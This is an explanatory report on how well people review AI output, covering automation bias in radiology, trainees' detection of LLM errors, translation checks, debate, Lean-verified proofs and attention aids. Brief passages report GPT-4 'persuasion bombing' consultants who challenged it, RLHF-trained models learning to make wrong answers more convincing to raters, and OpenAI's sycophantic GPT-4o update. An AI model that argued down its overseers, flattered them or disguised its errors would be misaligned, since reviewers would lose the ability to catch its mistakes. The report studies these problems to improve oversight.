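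The Commission's experiment gives another reason for doubt. Before making their choices, all the professionals saw a table of their own stated preferences, such as a strong preference for men. They still acted on those preferences. However, the experiment had no comparison group that did not see the table.

None of these experiments made people aware of their own prejudice and then measured whether they detected more bias in an AI. A course on unconscious bias may be worthwhile for other reasons, but an employer shouldn't count it as training in checking AI outputs. Practice with paired cases is more like the task of checking outputs, but it also needs testing.

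The practice should include biases that people don't expect. In an exploratory analysis by Wilson and colleagues, participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when a severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49% when it contradicted them. They may have been watching only for the kind of discrimination they already knew about. A trainer could include pairs in which the system favours the group that reviewers expect it to disadvantage. The trainer could also include pairs in which it treats both groups alike, so that reviewers don't learn to see bias everywhere.

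## Reviewing work outside one's own expertise

A reviewer can swap the names on two job applications without knowing anything about the job, but most other checks require some knowledge of the subject. The experiment mentioned earlier with mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) suggests how far such knowledge protects a reviewer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. An AI system appeared to suggest a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

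| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong AI suggestions but did not remove it. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists rated between five and six correctly on average, while the inexperienced radiologists rated between two and three correctly. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job.

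When the suggestions were right, all three groups were about equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases couldn't have told its experts from its beginners.

The AI system wasn't real, and the ratings had no consequences. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make. Like the Qazi trial, the experiment had no comparison without AI, so some of the gap between the last two columns may exist because the correct suggestions helped.

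### Later studies of experience and wrong advice

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a sharper divide between junior and senior trainee radiologists. Twenty trainees each read 15 written descriptions of breast scans, with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. The ten trainees in their first three years chose correctly 77% of the time when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. The ten in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, chose correctly 91% and 89% of the time, respectively.

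The advanced trainees also knew which estimates to doubt. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence was 5 in the right estimates and 1 in the wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the others. But the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so anyone who understood the description had a good chance of noticing. Smaller errors might have misled the advanced trainees too.

A study with commercial software also found that experience helped. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) on 20 scans, once with the software and once without it. The software had wrongly marked ten harmless spots. The three least experienced radiologists were certain that these spots were harmless in 19 of 30 ratings without the software, but in only 7 of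 30 with it. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 both times.

With the software, the beginners found every real aneurysm, compared with 69% without it, so they still had reason to use it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a much weaker system, which was right on only 12 of 21 sets of X-rays. Its feedback made student and qualified radiographers more accurate overall, but not when the feedback was wrong. It also didn't help the students on X-rays that showed an injury or disease.

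Qualified readers did much worse with AI than without it when the system missed a cancer. In a 2026 eye-tracking study led by Adnan Taib at the University of Nottingham, ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the system missed the cancer in 14 cases. In those cases, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that they looked at these images less often and for less time when the AI had raised no concern.

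Experts may have resisted the false aneurysms but overlooked the cancers the AI missed because a false alarm is easier to check. It marks one spot, which the expert can inspect and dismiss. When the AI misses a cancer, the expert has the whole image to search, and the lack of a prompt makes searching seem less necessary. This is only a plausible guess, since one study had just three experts and the other had ten.

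### What medical trainees caught

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 137 trainee family doctors in China judged whether ChatGPT-4o's answers to medical exam questions were correct. Half of the selected answers were right and half were wrong. The trainees worked in group sessions so that they couldn't look anything up. Some accounts state that medical trainees detect 55% of AI hallucinations, and 44.2% in complex cases. Both numbers come from this study, but neither is the share of wrong answers that the trainees caught.

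The trainees correctly judged 55% of all the answers, right and wrong. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%. The trainees typically caught only 26% of the wrong answers.

The 44.2% is ChatGPT-4o's own score, not the trainees', on the part of the exam with clinical cases, after experts had checked its work. The trainees did judge answers less accurately on that part than on the rest.

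Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, ran a similar exercise with 148 final-year students in London. During a revision lecture, the students judged GPT-3.5's answers to ten exam questions, five of which it got wrong. The table shows both studies' results in the same terms, with d′ and c calculated from the group figures. The London rates are averages of the published results for each question.

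| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee doctors in China | 26% | 14% | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Medical students in London | 71% | 43% | 0.73 | −0.20 |

The London students caught nearly three times as many wrong answers, but mostly because they were more suspicious. They were only somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and even that is uncertain because the questions differed and about 40% of the students had stopped responding by the end. Some students also judged answers correctly but gave vague or wrong reasons. When the researchers left them out, the median share of students who judged an answer correctly fell from 61% to 56%.

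At these rates, a reviewer's approval can add little assurance that an answer is correct. If an AI system got 20 of every 100 answers wrong, about as many as ChatGPT-4o did on the Chinese exam, reviewers who performed like the trainees would approve about 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 69 of the 80 correct ones. About 18% of the approved answers would then be wrong, compared with 20% before review.

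### Whether general training can replace knowledge

Zhou and colleagues recommend teaching AI literacy and critical thinking, but they didn't test such a course. They found that trainees who used AI more often judged its answers by stricter standards. That result shows how suspicious the trainees were, not how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The paper is also inconsistent about trainees who thought they understood AI well, linking that belief to stricter standards in one place and more lenient ones in another.

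Waldock and colleagues argue that students must know the subject before they can appraise an AI answer. That is plausible, but their study doesn't prove it, because they didn't test the students' knowledge separately and treated a correct verdict as a sign of knowledge. The students mostly credited their pathology lessons and case-based teaching. Only 5% of those who answered a question about writing prompts for clinical use had heard of the idea.

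Short courses can make people feel better prepared. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which junior hospital doctors compared AI answers about a fictional patient and learned a method for appraising them. The share who felt confident appraising AI output rose from 60% to 80%. Nobody tested whether they caught more errors. A doctor who feels more confident without knowing more medicine may be less likely to ask for help.

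General ability may help. According to a University of Warwick summary of *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, business students with strong grades, good writing skills and some scepticism about AI were better at recognising hallucinations. But this is a correlation, and strong students probably also knew more about the subject.

General training can still teach checks that require no special knowledge. Suppose a council officer who isn't an engineer has to review an AI summary of a school roof survey. The officer can compare every figure with the survey, redo the sums, and make sure the summary includes all the surveyor's recommendations. If the summary calls the rust on the beams "superficial", the officer can check whether the survey does too.

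An officer who compares an AI summary with the surveyor's report can confirm that the summary states a conclusion faithfully if the surveyor wrote that conclusion. If the surveyor only recorded measurements and the AI system drew the conclusion, even a careful comparison won't tell the officer whether it is right. A course can teach people to notice this difference, which may be the most useful thing it can offer a reviewer outside the subject.

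*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests a similar reason for the mixed results of AI in medicine. A doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The review presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

### When the expert is no better at the task

Job titles are a poor guide to who has the necessary knowledge. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether tutors had praised pupils effectively, for example by mentioning effort instead of talent. After a short lesson on effective praise, everyone judged 20 examples without AI and then 80 with advice from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time.

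The paper reports that tutors followed wrong advice 66% of the time and the others 74%, but these averages include the examples that people judged without AI. The table uses the published results to separate examples judged with AI from those judged without it.

| | Trained tutors | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right decisions with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
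| Wrong decisions without AI, on the kind of example the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong decisions when the AI was wrong | 69.6% | 79.6% |

The tutors were better at resisting wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the correct advice and were less accurate overall. Both groups would have scored higher, at 80%, if they had accepted all the advice.

Chen and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise. A simpler explanation is that the tutors were no more expert at this task, since they did no better than the others without AI. An employer choosing reviewers should therefore have them judge a few examples without AI before assuming that their profession qualifies them.

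### Lay readers and unfamiliar languages

Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms usually lack the medical training to check its answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked 300 people without medical expertise to rate answers to health questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They had no option of asking a professional, but many patients are in the same position.

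Translation is an extreme case because a reviewer who doesn't know the language can't read the text being checked. One common substitute is back-translation, in which a system translates the text back into the original language so that the reviewer can compare the two versions. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with doctors deciding whether to give patients machine-translated instructions for care after a hospital visit. Back-translation helped them find more of the clinically dangerous errors than an automatic quality rating did, but the rating was better at helping them decide when to rely on a translation in general.

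Back-translation can also hide an error. Suppose a system translating "take once daily" into Spanish leaves "once" unchanged. In Spanish, *once* means eleven. A back-translation that reads "take eleven daily" would expose the mistake, but a system that produces the most plausible English could return "take once daily", and the reviewer would approve the faulty translation. Back-translation can introduce errors too, so a strange result doesn't prove that the translation is wrong.

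Another method is to ask specific questions about the text. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), Ki, Duh and Carpuat gave people who read only the original language a table of questions, with answers drawn from the original and from the translation. The tables improved people's decisions about which translations to share more than explanations of the translation's quality did. For the medicine label, a question such as "How many times a day?" would direct attention to the most important detail. This only works if someone thinks to ask about that detail, and the answers from the translation also have to pass through a machine.

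### Asking the model to defend its answer

A reviewer who can't judge an answer may be tempted to check it with the system that wrote it. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognise hallucinations. Of the comments that described verification, 30% involved going back to the same model to repeat the question, ask for more detail or a source, or ask how confident it was.

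Repeating a question can reveal an error if the answers differ, since they can't all be right, but matching answers may repeat the same mistake. Some of the students had seen a model stick to a wrong answer however often they asked, and others had seen it accept a wrong solution they had proposed, so neither a firm reply nor an apology is good evidence of whether an answer is correct.

Professionals run into the same difficulty. Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, studied how management consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to validate GPT-4's answers. When the consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed, GPT-4 often responded with more arguments for its original answer, which the paper calls "persuasion bombing". A consultant who knew the subject could at least test those arguments, but each reply would give anyone else more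 material that they couldn't judge.

Training methods may have made AI errors harder for reviewers to catch. Developers commonly train language models partly on people's ratings, which makes the models more likely to produce answers people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training with raters who had only a few minutes and couldn't fully check the work. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 for programming.

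Answers that looked right earned approval whether or not they were right, so the training rewarded whatever made errors harder to notice. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. The experiment used small, now outdated models, so its percentages can't be applied to current ones.

A related problem appeared in a widely used product in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too eager to agree with users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed. The flattery got through OpenAI's checks before release, even though flattery is easier to spot than a well-hidden error. Reviewers working outside their own subject should therefore give no weight to how convincing an answer is, since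 developers may have trained the system to be convincing.

### Substitutes for expertise

Reviewers who lack knowledge of a subject can sometimes rely on evidence they can interpret instead. Opening the cited source is the most familiar way to do this. It shows whether the source supports the claim, but a non-expert may not know whether the source is sound or applies to the case in question.

Someone who can't read computer code may still be able to check it by running it. One student in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey described code for a small electronic device that looked correct but failed when tried. Similarly, a payroll officer can test an AI-written formula for holiday pay on past cases that staff worked out by hand.

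A few successful tests prove less than they seem to. If the formula is wrong for 2% of employees, the chance that 20 randomly chosen cases reveal this is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The officer would need about 149 cases for a 95% chance. It is usually quicker to choose unusual cases, such as someone who changed from full-time to part-time work mid-year, but recognizing them takes some knowledge of payroll. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, some of the models' faulty programs passed every test the human raters had written.

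It is often best to pass the work to someone who knows the subject, provided that this person judges it before seeing the AI's conclusion. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists misrated 54.5% of the images that came with wrong suggestions. If two such radiologists erred independently, both would be wrong on about 30% of those images (0.545 × 0.545), but if the suggestions misled both on the same images, the second opinion wouldn't help.

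Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a research review, cites a study in which evaluators agreed only moderately on the type of hallucination in an answer and the risk it posed. A reviewer should therefore ask the expert a precise question, such as whether these measurements show that the roof is safe to walk on, rather than whether the summary is "all right".

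**Structured debate.** Two AI systems can argue for opposite answers while a person who lacks the relevant information decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters had read a story that the human judges hadn't. Judges who read a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't.

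This looks like the opposite of what Jones and colleagues found when a single assistant talked students out of correct answers. The important difference is probably that in a debate, someone has a reason to attack the false claim. The judges could also rely on the quotations, because software had confirmed they came from the story. In most professional disputes, though, interpreting the evidence requires expertise.

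Debate has had less consistent results elsewhere. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of debate with weaker AI models as the judges. Debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't seen, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information and was less capable than the debaters. A reviewer outside the subject usually has both disadvantages. Debate also requires someone to put forward the right answer, and two systems that share a mistaken assumption may never question it.

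In mathematics, software can check proofs, replacing the expert for part of the work. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, using a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the theorem shows that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs.

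Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, has verified the proof. This shows that the formal statement follows from its definitions, and nobody has to trust the AI system or follow its reasoning. But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture people wanted to prove.

The conjecture in this case says that in certain polynomials, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on the result. The guaranteed influence may shrink as the polynomial's degree grows, but no faster than a fixed power of the degree. Mathematicians already had a weaker theorem in which it may shrink exponentially. The two statements could differ in a single expression. Lean would also have certified a proof of the weaker theorem, and someone who saw only that the check had succeeded couldn't have told which of the two had been proved.

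Reading the statement and its definitions takes much less work than reading the whole proof, but it still requires an expert. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, reports that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it. Few workplace outputs can be formally verified, because writing a claim like "the roof is safe" in a formal language requires first deciding what counts as safe and which measurements to believe.

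### When to decline to sign off

A reviewer should decline to sign off when a claim that matters to the decision could be wrong and no check they can do would reveal the error. To apply this rule, the reviewer can write down what they would expect to find if each such claim were false. If a figure in the roof summary were wrong, the officer would expect to find a different figure in the survey. But the officer couldn't say what they would find if the conclusion about the rust were wrong, so they shouldn't approve that conclusion.

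A plausible explanation, a confident reply from the model and a lack of obvious mistakes don't count as checks, because a false claim can come with all three. The reviewer's seniority in another field doesn't count as a check either.

Declining doesn't have to hold up the whole document. The officer could write, "I have checked the figures and recommendations against the survey. I have not assessed whether the roof is safe, and an engineer needs to do so before the school reopens." The next person would then know that the roof still needs to be assessed, whereas a signature alone would suggest that somebody had already done it.

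The rule can be looser when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. An officer who can't read Polish might reasonably send out a machine-translated invitation to a street party after reading the back-translation, but shouldn't approve instructions for taking medicine that way. If no qualified person is available in time, the manager who needs the document can still decide to use it, but should know that nobody qualified has checked it.

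## Aids that direct a reviewer's attention

An employer who wants reviewers to catch more errors can train them, change what they see on the screen, or do both. The software might mark a doubtful sentence, show the source passage beside a claim, or add a second AI system's opinion. Such aids take little or no time to teach, but they can draw attention away from errors they don't mark.

### A traffic light beside the advice

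In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier tested AI-trained doctors with flawed ChatGPT advice, posted a trial of an aid meant to keep doctors from following such advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the results for 72 doctors, all trained in AI. As in the earlier trial, the doctors diagnosed six written cases, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of them. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers randomly assigned doctors to see it either alone or with the aid.

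The aid gave a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests and a rating of the particular piece of advice, with a traffic light. The researchers had three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the advice and averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it reached 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

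Doctors with the aid scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors without it, but the margin of error ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small. Both groups had trained in AI, so the aid provided something their training hadn't.

The score doesn't show how many errors the doctors caught. Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry, gives a scoring rule like the one MedPath lists for the earlier trial. The best final diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable one earned 9, and each other correct answer earned at most one. If a case was worth 36 points, replacing a wrong final diagnosis with the best one would raise the score for that case by at least 50 percentage points. A gain of 7.6 points would then equal roughly one more correct diagnosis per doctor over the six cases.

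The published average doesn't show whether that extra diagnosis came from a case with flawed advice or one with sound advice. An orange or green light may have encouraged doctors to accept sound advice they would otherwise have doubted. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those cases.

It is also unclear which part of the aid worked. The registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists only two groups, one that received both parts and one that received neither. The traffic light seems more likely to be the cause because it differed from case to case, but the reminder may have helped too. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, just telling people that 20% of an AI's recommendations were wrong reduced their errors.

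The traffic light may work less well in a hospital than it did in the trial. People wrote the trial's errors into the advice, so there was no particular reason for the three models to make the same ones. If GPT-5.1 had made a mistake itself, it might also miss that mistake when rating the advice, and perhaps the other two models would too.

### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three simpler aids in the 400-person experiment mentioned earlier. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice alone. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the advice with the words the model had been unsure of shown in red or pink. The fourth saw an argument that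 supported an answer without stating it.

The table restates the results for the logic questions, with d′ and c calculated from the group figures. It covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
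| Hidden answer | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting mostly made people more suspicious. They rejected 18 points more of the wrong advice, but also 14 points more of the correct advice. Surprisingly, the disclaimer did better, even though people couldn't follow its instruction to verify because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. It may have made them reread the argument. But this result rests on two questions and only just reached statistical significance. The disclaimer also didn't improve people's judgement of the advice on the bean jars.

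Hiding the answer made people less likely to use helpful advice on the jars, where they had to do the last calculation themselves. Only 67% moved their estimate towards the advice, compared with 91% of those who saw the number. Some probably decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

The way the software chose its highlights helps to explain why they were of so little use. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and Bo and colleagues coloured a word red when that probability was below about 37%. A low probability can reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A model might divide the probability between "large", "big" and "substantial" in a true sentence, so that whichever word it used was coloured red, yet give a high probability to a false percentage. Bo and colleagues didn't tell participants how the software chose the colours.

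More advanced methods assess whole claims. One asks a model the same question several times and marks the claims that change between answers. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a tool for marking uncertain passages, warns that this kind of uncertainty measure is lowest when a model repeats the same false claim every time, and that readers may reasonably assume somebody has checked the unmarked text.

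### Marking errors and omissions

Highlights can work much better when they are accurate. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment in which business researchers at the consulting firm Accenture had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They could use ChatGPT drafts as much or as little as they liked.

One group received plain drafts. A second group received drafts with possible falsehoods marked in orange and a list, in blue, of things in the prompt that the draft had left out. A third group received the same drafts and list, with text that matched the prompt or other sources also marked in purple.

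People given plain drafts found 17% of the omissions. People whose drafts had errors and omissions marked found 54% and didn't take significantly longer. Adding the purple marks didn't help, as the group that had them found 48% of the omissions and took 43% longer on the first summary and 61% longer on the second.

This is one of the few aids that helped with omissions, but the blue list covered only items from the prompt that were missing from the draft. For the library summary, such a list could have included the time of day when staff gave out the forms, if the model had received the full survey report. It couldn't have revealed the railway closure that the council's evaluation of the Halden buses never mentioned.

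Accenture also didn't have a working tool that could do all this. People had helped make the highlights, so the experiment shows what reviewers might do with a good highlighter but doesn't test how good existing ones are. The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, but MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't report how many of these each group found. Without those figures, an employer can't tell whether the marks made people less careful with the rest of the text.

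The aid doesn't seem to have taught people much. Afterwards, all three groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they were more aware of the errors to look for. An employer who removed the highlights might therefore lose most of the benefit.

### Explanations and evidence

An explanation of the AI's reasoning can backfire, even though a reviewer could check it for flaws. *To Believe or Not To Believe* shows why, in an experiment where 162 participants judged facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. The published averages are enough to calculate the catch rates and false alarm rates.

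| What people could see | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 74% | 9% | 1.97 | 0.35 | 46 |
| Three relevant passages | 81% | 16% | 1.87 | 0.07 | 33 |
| An AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.83 | 1.16 | 25 |

Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 81% to 86%, but the number of errors people missed differed greatly. The explanations barely changed d′, so they didn't clearly make people worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, but they made people much more willing to accept both. That would be reasonable if errors were rare and harmless, but not for a reviewer whose job is to find them.

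The experiment may have made explanations look less useful than they could be. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. Its explanations sometimes contradicted a wrong answer anyway. People who saw the explanations also couldn't open the article. A reviewer with a more neutral explanation and access to the source might do better.

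Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated evidence from verdicts more carefully in *Human-AI Complementarity*. At Google DeepMind, they built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They tested it on sentences from real chatbot answers and focused on 280 that it was unsure about. Only about 60% of its verdicts on these were right.

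When raters saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly. They scored 64% on sentences it had misjudged, compared with 62% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong.

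A verdict can still be useful if reviewers can check it quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an aid for courts in Los Angeles, where staff have about four minutes to check a debt case before a judge rules against someone who hasn't responded. The aid suggested whether the case met each legal requirement and highlighted the supporting quotation or table in the original filing. In a study of 66 law students, those using the aid were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that meant searching many pages, where the aid cut errors by up to 62%.

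A law student who sees the date of the last payment in the filing can work out whether the debt is too old, whatever the aid recommends. The raters in the Google DeepMind experiment had to decide what several websites proved together, which is harder to do at a glance. Highlighting alone isn't enough, though. In a test reported in *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers with the supporting facts highlighted. The highlights made them faster but also more inclined to believe an answer was right.

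### Raters who repeated the model's mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two aids on a much wider range of work. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a plan for an AI agent was dangerous or whether a model was being deceptive. Three people, who either all had the same aid or all had none, judged each question, and the researchers used their most common answer.

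The first of the aids showed raters up to three possible answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short reason. The second used Gemini to split the question into smaller ones, answer those where its confidence was high and leave the rest to the rater.

| | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% without the aid, 61.7% with it | 36.7% without, 20.6% with | Up 7.3 points |
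| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% without the aid, 64.5% with it | 36.2% without, 21.8% with | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Sonnet was wrong on about 35 of every 100 questions. Unaided raters got about 13 of those 35 right, while raters given Sonnet's candidate answers got about 7. An employer who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the aid was harmless, even though it removed nearly half of the corrections that justify having a human reviewer.

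Accuracy on dangerous plans described in detail fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first aid and to 84.9% with the second, while accuracy on safe plans rose. People caught fewer dangerous plans and raised fewer false alarms, as they would if they had become less suspicious.

These comparisons are observational, because the researchers ran each condition as a separate study and their records don't establish that participants were randomly assigned. Only 11 people judged the agent plans without an aid, so a few unusually careful raters could account for much of that difference. "Wrong" refers to the model's own answer in a separate test, not to the advice a rater saw. For some factual questions, the models could search the web in that test but not when helping raters, which may explain part of a 26-point fall in accuracy with the candidate answers on one set of factual questions.

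The raters' choices still suggest that they were following the model. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about which reply a person would prefer. Picking at random from the two or three answers would have succeeded at least a third of the time. The answers were in random order and raters didn't see the model's ranking, so the reasons beside the answers probably misled them.

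The second aid was meant to direct people to the uncertain parts, but it mostly gave them finished work to approve. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller answers, and it left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

A smaller study had a less worrying result. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that seeing a model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. The paper calls this overreliance, but people did no worse on those questions with the aid than without it. The model was unsure about all 122 questions, so its wrong answers may have been less persuasive.

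### AI reviewers on planted errors

An AI system can produce its own list of a text's faults instead of helping a person check it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several general models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, and the worst found 30. The general models together found 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93.

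The BMJ's reviewers, by comparison, found about a third of the planted errors even after training. The papers and errors were different, so this doesn't prove that AI systems are better, but GPT-5.5 is a cheap addition to a human review, at about four cents for each error found.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. To create one of them, Litvak deleted a paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took and everything they excluded. Without that statement, a careful reader would wonder whether they had tried several analyses and published the most flattering one.

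Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the planted errors, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Many of the other comments may have been right, since the original papers had faults of their own. A reviewer would have to go through all the comments and might start dismissing them if enough were wrong. The count of 71 is approximate, because an AI system matched the comments to the planted errors and Litvak checked only some of the matches.

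### When the aid and the model make the same error

Running the same model three times on Litvak's papers found no additional errors, while adding different models found many. A second opinion that makes the same mistakes as the first doesn't help, and it can do harm, because a reviewer who sees no warning, or sees two systems agree, has less reason to look for errors.

A simple formula shows how much overlap an aid can have with the model before it does more harm than good:

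catch rate with the aid = f × a + (1 − f) × u

Here f is the share of errors that the aid flags, a is the reviewer's catch rate on flagged errors, and u is the catch rate on unflagged ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of errors without help. With the aid, the reviewer comes to rely on the flags and catches 90% of flagged errors but only 20% of the rest. An aid that flags 70% of the errors raises the overall catch rate to 69%. If the aid shares most of the model's mistakes and flags only 20% of the errors, the overall catch rate falls to 34%.

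With r as the unaided catch rate, the aid breaks even when:

f = (r − u) ÷ (a − u) = (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 43%

These figures are invented, but the fall in attention is realistic. When the readers in the British breast-screening study used the AI, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than when they worked without it. If reviewers kept checking unflagged text as well as before, even a poor aid wouldn't lower their catch rate, though its false alarms would waste their time.

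Two AI systems are more likely to share errors than a person and an AI system are. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors went together, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that two reviewers fail on exactly the same questions. It was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 for people and models. So a second model is useful, but it can't fully replace a person who hasn't seen the first model's answer.

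Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can be highly certain of a false answer even when they have the correct knowledge. This weakens any aid that sends people only the outputs about which the AI is unsure, because reviewers never see the confident mistakes. Jain and colleagues did get good results that way: when their fact-checker handled the sentences it was confident about and groups of people with evidence decided the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and reviewers, and even the best rule for each did slightly worse on average than relying only on whichever was more accurate, the people or the model.

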